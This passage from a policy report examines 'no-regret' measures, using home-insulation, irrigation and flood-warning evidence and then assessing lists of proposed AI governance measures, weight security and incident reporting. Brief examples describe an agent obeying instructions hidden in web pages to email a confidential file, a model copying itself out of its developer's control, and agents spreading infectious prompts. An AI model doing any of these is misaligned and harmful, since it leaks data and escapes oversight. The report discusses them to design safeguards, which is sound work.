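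Even so, only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes insulated, compared with less than 1% of the others. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each home insulated, on top of roughly $5,000 for the work.

To estimate the savings, the researchers in effect compared energy use in the whole encouraged group with that in the whole control group, including households that never took part, and attributed the difference to the extra homes that had the work done. For example, if energy use falls by 1% across the encouraged group and the campaign leads an extra 5% of its homes to be insulated, then those extra homes must save about 20% each. The method works as long as the canvassing itself did not change how people heated their homes, and the researchers found no change among encouraged households that stayed uninsulated.

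| Per home | Projected by the audit | Measured in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved each year | 56 million BTU | 17 million BTU |
| Lifetime savings, discounted at 3% a year | $9,810 | $2,920 |
| Average cost of the work | $4,585 | $4,585 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Annual return to society | 3.1% | −7.8% |

The measured lifetime savings and the two measured returns assume the improvements last 16 years. A negative return means the savings never cover the original outlay, even without discounting. The difference between household and government discount rates, which decided the insulation example at the start of this report, therefore doesn't matter here. Fowlie and colleagues tried nine combinations of lifespan and discount rate, and the savings covered between 31% and 76% of the cost.

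Society does worse than the household, even though it also gets cleaner air, because a gas bill pays for pipes as well as gas. When an insulated home buys less gas, the company still has to maintain the pipes, and it recovers the money from other customers. The researchers therefore valued the saved gas at its wholesale price, about a third of the retail price. They also counted each ton of avoided carbon dioxide as a $38 benefit, the US government's estimate of the damage a ton does. The IPCC's no-regret test excludes that benefit, so the insulation fails it by more than the table shows.

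The researchers attributed most of the shortfall in savings to the audit software, which overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25% and so overstated how much they could save. They found little sign of the rebound effect, a popular explanation for disappointing savings, in which people turn up the heating because it has become cheaper. A rebound would have made the programme look worse than it was, because a warmer house is also a benefit. Surveyors who visited homes with thermometers on cold days found that insulated homes were perhaps 0.7°F warmer, a difference that could easily be chance, and that their thermostats were set slightly lower. The researchers estimated that even an increase of 10°F would have been worth less than $30 a year to the household.

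### The critics, and what later studies found

Efficiency advocates attacked the study as soon as a draft appeared in 2015, and some of their objections are good. For example, part of the money went on repairs that were never meant to lower bills. *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study*, from the American environmental group NRDC, cites replacing a furnace to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning. Safety and related work averaged about $1,000 per home across the programme homes in the study. But subtracting that from the $4,585 cost still leaves slightly more than the highest of the nine savings estimates.

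The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a research group that promotes such programmes, complained that the study ignored health, safety and comfort. It argued that researchers should either count all the benefits or charge the programme only for the extra cost of saving energy (ACEEE 2015). This principle is right but difficult to apply. An official evaluation credited each insulated home with nearly $5,000 for reduced deaths. Fowlie and colleagues traced the figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, and to a series of assumptions used to convert the answers into death rates. They also pointed out that the evaluation left out the cost of the radon and formaldehyde that build up when a house is sealed. The health benefits remain uncertain, but they might make a programme for poor families worth having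 even if it is a bad way to save energy.

The experiment's sample was also small. Nadel (2016), in *Why Economists and Energy Efficiency Practitioners Need to Work Together*, observed that it had yielded data on only 436 insulated homes, so the draft relied on a comparison between applicants who had received the work and those who had not. The 2018 version leads with the experiment, but its estimate of a 20% cut in energy use has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. At the top of that range, the work would roughly pay for itself at a 3% discount rate, though the savings would still be only about half of what the audit projected. The comparison among applicants gives a more precise and less favourable estimate, with savings of 8% to 10%. The evidence that the projections were much too high is therefore stronger than the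 evidence for any particular rate of loss.

Finally, Michigan might not be typical. ACEEE cited preliminary results from a national evaluation that put benefits at 1.7 times costs. The experiment also took place during a surge of stimulus funding, and ACEEE's *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015) objected to generalising from those years even to the programme's normal operation. Insulating poor families' homes is also an expensive way to save energy. In figures that Nadel reproduces, low-income programmes cost 14.2 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, while other residential programmes averaged 3.3 cents. The Michigan results are therefore weak evidence about other efficiency measures, such as efficient light bulbs.

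Those results do seem relevant to insulation elsewhere. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, studied more than 9,800 homes in the Illinois branch of the same programme and found that the average home achieved about 51% of its projected savings. Errors in the engineering model, especially about wall insulation, could explain up to 41% of the shortfall. Uneven workmanship could explain up to 43%, the amount by which the shortfall would shrink if every contractor performed like the best 5%. The rebound effect could explain no more than 6%. These shares may overlap, but they suggest different remedies. Checking the model against past energy bills would help with the modelling errors, and training and inspection would help with the workmanship.

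A wider review, *A Systematic Review of Energy Efficiency Home Retrofit Evaluation Studies* (Giandomenico, Papineau and Rivers, 2022), supports this. It collected 39 evaluations of 23 programmes, all using bills or consumption data, and none reported savings of 50% or more. Insulation does reduce energy use, but a measure can do that and still cost more than it saves. The Campbell Collaboration's review, *Residential energy efficiency interventions*, also found that insulation reduces energy use, though it warns that the evidence is limited and that many of the studies have a high risk of bias.

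The most useful finding from Illinois may be that energy-related benefits alone exceeded the cost in about 42% of the homes. Insulation is thus a good measure for some houses and a bad one for others, a difference that the programme's average conceals. This resembles the leaking pipes discussed earlier, except that nobody could reliably tell which houses would benefit, because the software used to choose the improvements was also the source of the error.

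A policy to promote a measure can fail even when the measure itself works. Nadel describes research on government rebates for efficient refrigerators, dishwashers and washing machines, which found that 73% to 92% of recipients would have bought the same appliance anyway. An efficient refrigerator might be no-regret for its owner, but evaluating the rebate requires comparing what customers bought with what they would have bought without it.

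### Efficient irrigation

The toolkit by Watkiss and colleagues gives better irrigation efficiency as an example of a no-regret option, and compares such options to energy-saving measures in mitigation. Drip pipes deliver water to the roots, so a farmer who uses them loses much less than one who floods the field. Irrigation takes 70% of the water that people extract worldwide, so even a modest improvement would seem to free up a great deal.

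Some of the irrigation water that misses a crop runs back to the river or seeps into an aquifer, and somebody else uses it. In *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) argue that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to others, and that scientists have long known this.

For example, suppose a river carries 200 units of water past a group of farms. The farmers divert 100, their crops consume 60, and the other 40 drain back, so towns downstream receive 140. The government then pays for drip irrigation, which delivers 90% of the diverted water to the crops.

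| | Water diverted | Consumed by crops | Returned to river | Left for towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old irrigation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
| Drip, same crops | 67 | 60 | 7 | 140 |
| Drip, more crops | 80 | 72 | 8 | 128 |

If the farmers grow the same crops, they divert a third less water, but the towns gain nothing because the crops still consume 60 units. Getting more crop from each unit of water also gives farmers a reason to plant more land or switch to crops that need more water. In the bottom row, the farmers divert 20% less than before and can truthfully report a saving, but the towns lose 12 units.

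The toolkit's value-for-money guidance would miss this. It suggests checking that an irrigation technology delivers the desired reduction in "volumes used for irrigation", and a project officer who measured the water entering the canal would find that reduction. Grafton, Perry and Williams warn in *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency* that the resulting loss of stream flow and groundwater can impose very large costs on other users.

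Drip irrigation can still save water for the basin if the surplus would otherwise have evaporated or drained into the sea or a salty aquifer. It can also be a good investment for the farmer, who may get a larger harvest. But it can't justify a public subsidy for saving water unless somebody has checked where the surplus was going.

Grafton and colleagues recommend measuring water across the whole basin, capping extractions, and studying how irrigators respond to subsidies. Measurement matters as much as the cap because, in the example, a cap of 80 units on diversions would still permit the outcome in the bottom row. A cap that accounted for the smaller return flow could protect the towns. With these controls, efficient irrigation might come close to no-regret, but the measure would then include the cap, and farmers who lost water under the cap would regret it.

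### Early warnings of storms and floods

A flood warning gives people time to move themselves, their animals and their tools to higher ground. Storms and floods already do so much damage that warnings could be worth paying for whatever happens to the climate. Watkiss and colleagues report that the floods of 1997–98 in Kenya affected almost a million people and cost between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion, and that the worst cyclones in Samoa have caused losses worth more than 30% of a year's national output.

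In *A Cost Effective Solution to Reduce Disaster Losses in Developing Countries* (2012), the World Bank economist Stéphane Hallegatte made a widely cited estimate of what developing countries would gain if their weather services and warning systems reached the standard of rich countries. He put the benefits at between $4 billion and $36 billion a year, and the cost at around $1 billion. He extrapolated the benefits rather than measuring them, starting from estimates of what forecasts and warnings are worth in Europe, which themselves involved assumptions, and adjusting for developing countries' populations and greater exposure to hazards.

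| Benefit | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Less damage to property | $0.3–2 billion |
| About 23,000 lives saved | $0.7–3.5 billion |
| Better everyday decisions in farming, energy and other industries | $3–30 billion |

Most of the total comes from the bottom row, which has little to do with disasters. It covers benefits such as a farmer choosing a dry week for the harvest, and its range is tenfold because the size of the gain was very uncertain. Without that row, the benefits are roughly $1 billion to $5.5 billion, so in the worst case the systems only break even.

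However, the figures in the middle row are based on a value of only about $30,000 to $150,000 per life, while US regulators use several million dollars. At $1 million per life, the lives saved would be worth $23 billion a year, and the other rows would hardly matter. The case for warnings is therefore much firmer than any particular ratio, provided they save lives on roughly this scale.

That is difficult to verify because, as Watkiss and colleagues point out, floods and droughts vary so much from year to year that evaluators struggle to tell whether a measure reduced the damage or the weather was milder. A warning also helps only if somebody passes it on, people believe it, and they have somewhere to go. A country that buys radar but has no working phone network may get little for its money, and people could start staying at home after repeated false alarms. A weather service can at least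 count false alarms and missed storms, which makes warning systems easier to correct than wall insulation that nobody inspects after it is installed.

### Barriers or hidden costs?

The barriers that Watkiss and colleagues blame for the neglect of such measures are of two kinds. Some are market failures that policy might correct, which keep people from taking worthwhile measures, and others are costs that the analyst overlooked.

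| Barrier | Market failure or uncounted cost? |
|---|---|
| The benefits go to other people or have no market price | Market failure |
| People can't get finance | Market failure if sound borrowers can't get loans; a cost if lending to them is risky |
| People lack information | Market failure if a cheap campaign would fix it; otherwise partly a cost |
| People distrust new techniques | Depends on whether they are right |
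| The measure takes up land or labour | Uncounted cost |
| The measure is troublesome to organise | Uncounted cost, unless an agency can organise it more cheaply |

Many of these reasons for low adoption can be classed as either barriers or costs, so a list of barriers can't by itself show that a measure is no-regret. Advocates and sceptics can always disagree about whether a barrier or a cost explains a low adoption rate.

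The Michigan experiment offers some evidence because it removed several barriers at once. The work was free, and canvassers explained it and helped with the forms. In a statement from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), Greenstone said the researchers took the low response to mean that insulation carries "substantial non-monetary costs". Their companion paper, *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, valued the energy savings at between $1,500 and $3,600 per participating household. On that interpretation, a family that turned down the offer must have thought the trouble outweighed these savings, or doubted that the savings would appear.

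But the take-up figures don't show how much of the trouble comes from insulation itself rather than from the application process. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and a social security card for every resident, and the wait could exceed a year. About 15% of the encouraged households applied, but only 6% got the work done. Some of the other applicants were ineligible, missed appointments, or had homes that the auditors considered unsafe for the contractors. A homeowner who pays a builder directly avoids most of this but still has to clear the attic. LSE's *Energy efficiency is a tough sell even when it is free* (2015), an article on the companion paper, calls for better measurement of such non-monetary burdens alongside field measurements of the savings.

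The hidden costs are also separate from the low returns. The −2.3% in the table excludes the household's time and the $1,000 spent on recruiting it, so including either would make the result worse. The finding comes from homes where the work was done, so it doesn't depend on why other households refused. This suggests that a better way to distinguish a barrier from a cost is to add up everything that people who adopted the measure gained and lost. If they did well, whatever stopped their neighbours was probably a barrier. In Michigan they did badly on average, so the families who distrusted the promised savings were right to do so.

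In Illinois, insulation paid off for about four homes in ten. Some owners elsewhere may well be missing a good investment because they don't know whether it would pay off in their own house. A general campaign claiming that insulation pays off would mislead the owners of the other six in ten homes.

### "No regrets" as an upper limit

Around 1990, American climate policy shifted from treating no-regret measures as a starting point to treating them as a limit. In January 1989 James Baker, the new Secretary of State, told an IPCC working group that governments should not wait until they had resolved every uncertainty. He said they should begin with steps that were already justified on other grounds, such as saving energy, replanting forests and cutting the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer and also trap heat. But President George H. W. Bush's administration then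 resisted going much further. It opposed the binding limits on carbon dioxide that several European governments wanted, and the climate convention that countries signed in 1992 contained none.

C. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, and David Rivkin defended the administration's approach in a 1991 *Foreign Policy* article, "A 'No Regrets' Environmental Policy". The position was more reasonable then than it may seem now. The IPCC had said in its first assessment, in 1990, that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Replacing power stations and factories early is expensive and hard to reverse, and a country that waited might have better technology and forecasts when it acted. Measures with other benefits could also win support from people who would have voted against anything presented as climate policy.

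The IPCC's test leaves avoided climate change out of the benefits, so a government that takes only the measures that pass treats avoided climate damage as worth nothing. Suppose a measure costs $10 million, brings $9 million in other benefits, and has a one in ten chance of preventing $100 million of climate damage. The government would reject it to avoid a possible loss of $1 million, although the expected benefit from preventing damage is $10 million. It would make the same choice if the chance were nine in ten. No amount of evidence about the danger could change the policy, even though it was defended on the ground that the evidence was still coming in.

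A limit of this kind also makes it easy to take credit for very little. Countries had already agreed in 1987 to reduce CFCs to protect the ozone layer, so listing those cuts as climate policy added nothing to their existing plans. An AI developer could likewise present security work it needed anyway as its answer to loss of control.

Supporters of the limit can reply that the insulation results show governments were right to be wary of expensive measures, since even the supposedly free ones cost money. But the Michigan results are at least as big a problem for the no-regret test. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that, over 16 years and at a 3% discount rate, the insulation cost $201 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided, while the official estimate of the damage from a ton was $38. A measure that avoided a ton for $30 but had no other benefits would fail the no-regret test by definition.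 A government that used the test as its limit would have rejected that measure and kept insulating houses.

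## Lists of no-regret measures already proposed for AI

Over the past two years, several groups have published lists of AI measures that they call no-regret, low-regret or robust. The lists overlap a good deal, and most include reporting to governments, outside testing and more technical experts in public service. Support for these measures comes from argument, agreement among people who expect different futures, or experts' ratings. Nobody in the six main attempts calculated how the measures would perform across a range of futures or added up their full cost.

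### Governments that prepare instead of predicting

In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol. The participants discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person, and what "no-regrets" actions the US government could take to prepare for it. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they disagreed about when AGI might arrive but largely agreed that such actions were important.

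The Federation then drew up six options. The government could define dangerous capabilities and their warning signs, build its own capacity to test AI systems, and rehearse crises in war games. It could also open channels for developers to share information, including incident reports, set up a coordination hub modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, and work more closely with allies.

The Federation of American Scientists offered these six options for discussion, without giving their costs or claiming that any participant endorsed them. Many people at the event liked the idea of no-regret measures, but that doesn't show they thought these six qualified. The panellists applied the label most directly to planning and war games, which give officials some practice whatever happens. Oliver Stephenson, who works at the Federation, had warned participants in a paper before the event that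 some policies might be essential if AGI were imminent but "unnecessary or counterproductive" if AI developed more gradually.

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation now while acquiring the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. Its proposals include reporting and publication duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, better hiring, flexible legal definitions and security against theft. It also asks Congress not to override state AI laws before deciding what should replace them. The paper claims that all these measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies".

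Their most specific evidence concerns a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies each to send one email every few months. This estimate leaves out the work needed to write those emails. The rule asked for the results of internal safety tests and for details of how companies protected their models, so someone would have had to run the tests, and lawyers would probably have checked the answers. Companies that already ran such tests would have paid only for the paperwork and faced the risk of a leak, but others would have had to pay for the tests too.

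According to Winter and Bullock, no company covered by the rule objected to its basic idea. This is better evidence that the burden is small, although companies have reasons to appear cooperative. OpenAI and Anthropic did ask for changes to what they would report and how often.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money "a thousand times over". Whether it would depends on how much the money would help. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success would break even on average if success were worth $20 billion. For the programme to be worth a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $20 trillion.

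They also concede that if AI progress stalls, most of these preparations would be redundant. Unless the preparations had other uses, the money spent on them would then be wasted, so they would not be no-regret. They could be low-regret only if somebody set a limit on the loss, but Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hardly worry about the expense.

Experts may be scarcer than money. The US and the EU both struggle to fill important AI posts, partly because companies pay so much more, and nearly every item on the list needs such people. Time they spend reading companies' reports is time they can't spend testing models, so a government that approved each item separately could end up with more programmes than it can staff.

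Some people would object even if the preparation were free. A libertarian might expect officials who can regulate AI to find reasons to do so. Bullock (2026) acknowledges this objection in a shorter version of the argument, and claims only that the approach is better than the status quo "under most worldviews". That is easier to defend than calling the approach no-regret, because anyone who fears government more than AI would count a powerful regulator as a harm.

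Other lists use similar reasoning. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers low-cost measures with "minimal downside risk". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, uses the label in its title. The institute accepts that nobody knows how much automated research would speed up AI, but gives another reason to prepare, which is that if AI causes disruption and governments have no plan, public anger could lead to crude policies such as broad bans on new data centres.

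### When opponents agree

Another way to find robust measures is to ask people with opposing forecasts what they both support. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027* with others. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and expects it to spread gradually. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. At the time, the first group's median dates for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans ranged from 2030 to 2035. The second group expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

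The essay grew out of a workshop at which people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. They agreed on eleven points, six of which bear on policy:

- Researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so everyone should treat each system as possibly misaligned.
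- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Governments should have enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should look out for it.

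An article in Asterisk describes many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world". Agreement between two forecasters shows only that a measure is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, which is weaker than the no-regret test that this wording suggests. Suppose a measure loses 2 if progress is slow and gains 20 if people would otherwise lose control of AI. One person thinks the chance of losing control is 10%, another thinks it is 90%, and neither considers any other future. The measure is worth 0.2 on average to the first person (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2) and 17.8 to the second. Both support it, but it fails the no-regret test because it still loses 2 if progress is slow.

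The agreement would be more informative if the measures were more specific. "Independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems" could mean a week's visit or a permanent team with full access, and the two groups might disagree about which is worth the money. People who revise a text until everybody accepts it tend to remove such details. The essay also had no co-author who opposes AI regulation in general, and it didn't estimate what the measures would cost.

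People with opposed views can also share a mistake. Someone worried about climate change and someone worried only about heating bills could both have supported insulation in Michigan, and both would have relied on the same faulty software. In AI, both sides might support audits because they assume that audits find most serious problems, but their agreement wouldn't make that assumption correct.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals, from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, academics, the California legislature and members of Congress, looking for shared assumptions rather than shared recommendations. Most of the proposals depended on skilled staff and established processes for managing risk, but there was no consensus about which techniques reduce risk best. The finding supports hiring and training, since several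 policies would fail without them, but it gives developers little help in choosing particular safety practices.

### Expert ratings

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how far they agreed that each of 27 practices would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The share who agreed was highest for reporting incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. It was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection.

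These figures are of limited help because the researchers told the experts to assume that each practice was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. That assumption is reasonable for comparing the practices in principle, but much of the regret from a safety practice comes from poor execution, such as a careless test that gives false reassurance or a regulator that never reads the reports. A survey on home insulation with the same instructions would have left out the imperfect building work in the Illinois programme.

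Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that they heard from few people in industry. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 took part, and six of those (7.9%) worked in industry. The experts could mark a practice as technically infeasible, which few did, but the rating scale didn't cover costs, which makes it easier to agree that each of the 27 practices would reduce risk.

Later surveys have not filled this gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts rated how severe and likely 24 kinds of risk were, which sectors were vulnerable, and who was responsible for acting. The paper does not assess which remedies would work or examine their costs and side effects, and it recommends a separate study of effectiveness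 and practicality.

Two smaller studies did ask about feasibility. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024 and found that they thought the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), 16 experts considered 11 approaches and rated nearly all of them desirable, so priorities among them have to depend on feasibility and cost. The experts doubted that mandatory measures were feasible in the United States, and thought voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were more promising.

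### Scenarios without sums

A stricter approach is to test each measure against several possible futures and see where it fails. Marsh does this informally in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for AI Futures, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. He says that most of the organisation's staff tentatively agree with him. He considers four ways AGI might arrive: the US and China agree to slow down, the US government builds a lead and uses it to do safety research, companies with some concern for safety lead, or companies simply race.

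Marsh is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies, and he describes two. One is a joint committee of Congress to investigate AGI. The other is a chip policy that combines a register of where advanced AI chips are with a kit that would limit data centres to running approved models, so that they could not train new ones. He thinks these would make an agreement with China easier to verify and do little harm if no agreement came.

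However, all four of his futures include the arrival of AGI. If progress turned out to be slow, the committee would have wasted some of its members' time, but the kit could be an expensive mistake. Marsh expects using it widely would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors. He proposes developing the kit and trying it on small data centres first, which limits the possible loss, but he doesn't estimate the cost.

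*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes twenty policy options for Europe, chosen to perform well in five futures that range from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues assessed each option for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and robustness across the scenarios. This covers more of the five questions than the other lists do, but a robustness rating doesn't measure how much a government would lose if progress plateaued.

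*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision-making and uses it to argue for a "Scenario Response Registry", though it describes the method without running it. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and the participants would rehearse their responses.

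Mengesha calls this exchange of plans the cheapest form of coordination available, but he doesn't estimate its cost. He acknowledges that it could fail, for example if companies file plans they don't intend to follow, or if everyone treats filing as enough preparation.

He supports the proposal partly with experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the danger point was. A registry might help with a related problem by letting each company see what the others planned to do. The companies still wouldn't know where the danger point was, so the experiments only partly support the proposal.

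One has to return to climate policy to find support based on calculation. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives candidate policies from 100 model structures in the published literature and ranks the policies by minimax regret across all 100. A critic who objects to any of the models can rerun the comparison without it.

AI researchers have produced parts of such an analysis. Girven reports that his team at RAND ran 52 two-hour exercises in which policymakers, researchers and others worked through an AGI crisis. The exercises can reveal that a plan is missing, but they don't measure what the plan would be worth. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) calculates payoffs, but for strategies in an international race, not for developers' safety practices.

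The next table compares the lists on five measures that come up repeatedly.

| Measure | Federation of American Scientists | Winter and Bullock | Asterisk | Marsh | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Rated highest |
| Outside testing or audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Rated high |
| Whistleblower protection | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Rated high |
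| Experts in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not asked |
| Protecting models from theft | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Unsure | Mixed ratings |

The first four measures have some support and no open opposition. The last one divides people who take AI risk equally seriously.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and can usually remove its safeguards. Security specialists often describe protection using RAND's five-level scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 addresses professional hackers, SL3 addresses criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL4 addresses routine spying by capable states. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority.

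Winter and Bullock favour strong security because it keeps options open. A developer might discover before release that its model is very good at attacking power grids. It could then delay the release until the grids have better defences, but the delay would achieve much less if a foreign government had already copied the model's weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary security standards, though it could make them a condition of federal grants and contracts.

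None of the lists includes a cost estimate for SL5. It would probably require isolated networks, vetted staff and strict limits on who could work with the model weights, and the resulting research delays might cost more than the equipment. If a contract requires meeting a voluntary standard, a company that needs the contract still has to pay for compliance.

Marsh accepts that data centres at this level would greatly reduce theft, but he doubts that this would be good overall. Spies who steal a model also learn how advanced it is, so poor security works a little like transparency. With perfect security, a developer could automate its research and make very rapid progress without other countries noticing. Better security could also speed up the race, because companies have less reason to spend billions on a model they expect rivals to steal.

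This kind of doubt is more serious than doubt about whether a measure works. Suppose that SL5 costs 10, and that its main effect is either to prevent 40 of damage from theft or to cause 40 of damage by hiding dangerous progress. Let *q* be the probability that the good effect dominates. SL5 is worth adopting on average if

40*q* − 40(1 − *q*) − 10 > 0

which requires *q* to be above 62.5%. If the worst it could do were nothing, the condition would be 40*q* − 10 > 0, and 25% would be enough. The largest possible loss also rises from 10 to 50, so a measure like this is hard to call low-regret.

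These numbers are invented, and there are good replies to Marsh. Nobody can take back stolen weights, whereas a government that worries about secrecy can demand information from developers. If reporting duties removed the danger of hidden progress, the threshold in the example would fall back to 25%. Strong security, like efficient irrigation, might need a second measure alongside it. But reports to the US government would not reassure the Chinese government or reduce the stronger incentive to race.

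Marsh has similar doubts about several other policies. Limits on chip exports to China could preserve an American lead, but they also push China to build its own chips and encourage smuggling, which would make an agreement harder to verify. Preparing to sabotage rival data centres might persuade China to negotiate, or it might provoke an attack. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list for a comparable reason, since an official who could shut down a dangerous AI project in a day could use the same power to punish a company for its politics.

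Basic security is much easier to justify. It includes strong login checks, prompt software updates, limits on which employees can copy model weights, and alarms for unusually large transfers. These measures mainly stop criminals and disgruntled staff, whose thefts do little to help governments track each other's progress. Many also protect customers' data and trade secrets, so they could pay for themselves even if AI never becomes very dangerous.

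Basic security costs money and makes spying slightly harder, so Marsh's objection still partly applies. But the most capable states could probably get past basic security, and its likely harm is small compared with the thefts it prevents. Each step up the scale tends to cost more, and the overall effect becomes less certain. None of these writers has tried to work out at which level the extra security stops being worth it.

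## Incident logging and reporting

When an AI system causes harm or nearly does, its developer can record the event for its own staff, report it confidentially to a public authority, or publish it. Lists of no-regret measures tend to group all three under "incident reporting", which had the widest support in the expert survey described earlier. But a private log is cheap and useful in almost any future, provided somebody reads it, whereas a public report can itself do damage if it shows criminals how to repeat an attack. The value of a confidential report depends heavily on what officials do with it.

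### What to record, and who reads it

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. It describes each system by seven choices its designers had to make. The table applies those choices to an AI developer and gives one plausible design for each version.

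| Design choice | Internal log | Confidential report | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning or accountability | Accountability, and learning by other companies |
| Who reports to whom | Staff and automatic monitors to the safety team | Developer to a government office | Developer, users or journalists to everyone |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | The same, with a protected channel for security | Security incidents only after a fix |
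| How far the risk has developed | Any stage | Harm and serious near misses | Mostly harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Company policy | Either | Either |
| Anonymity | Staff can withhold their names | The authority knows the company and tells nobody else | The company's name is public |
| What happens next | Engineers fix the cause | Warnings to others, audits or penalties | Research, press coverage, lawsuits |

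The fourth row depends on how Wei and Heim divide an incident into stages. The first stage is a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, such as an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages. The hazard becomes a situation when someone connects the agent to a company's email. If the agent then tries to email a confidential file to a stranger and a filter blocks it, that is a near miss. If the email goes out, it is a harm event.

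A useful log entry has enough detail for someone else to work out the cause. The incident report template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, how much it could do unsupervised, which outside tools it could access, what safeguards it had, whom the incident affected, and what may have contributed to the incident.

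Incident logs need separate fields for intended and actual use because misuse and malfunction call for different remedies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 public AI incidents with companies' disclosures, includes a warning to its coders that public databases often record the misuser's aim as the system's purpose. For example, if a scammer uses an ordinary video tool to fake a video of a finance director, the database may list the tool's purpose as fraud.

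Engineers can use these records to fix a fault before it recurs. An authority that receives reports from five companies can spot a problem that each has met only once, and warn other companies. Having to report failures also gives a company more reason to prevent them, but it can make learning from incidents harder, because people who expect a fine report less. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, and they suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

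A developer's log covers only what the developer can observe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of one agent passing infectious code or prompts to another. The company that runs the first agent would not see what happened to the second, so somebody else has to report it. Some developers still have no way for users or the public to report such incidents.

### Pilots and railway workers

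The best-known confidential system is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has NASA run it because NASA has no power over airlines or pilots. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use a report to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports since the system began in 1975. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, some contained safety information available from no other source.

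That is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions. It is weaker evidence of how many accidents the system has prevented. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control also made flying safer, and no comparable group of airlines went without the system. Voluntary reports also can't measure how common a problem is. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report problems there.

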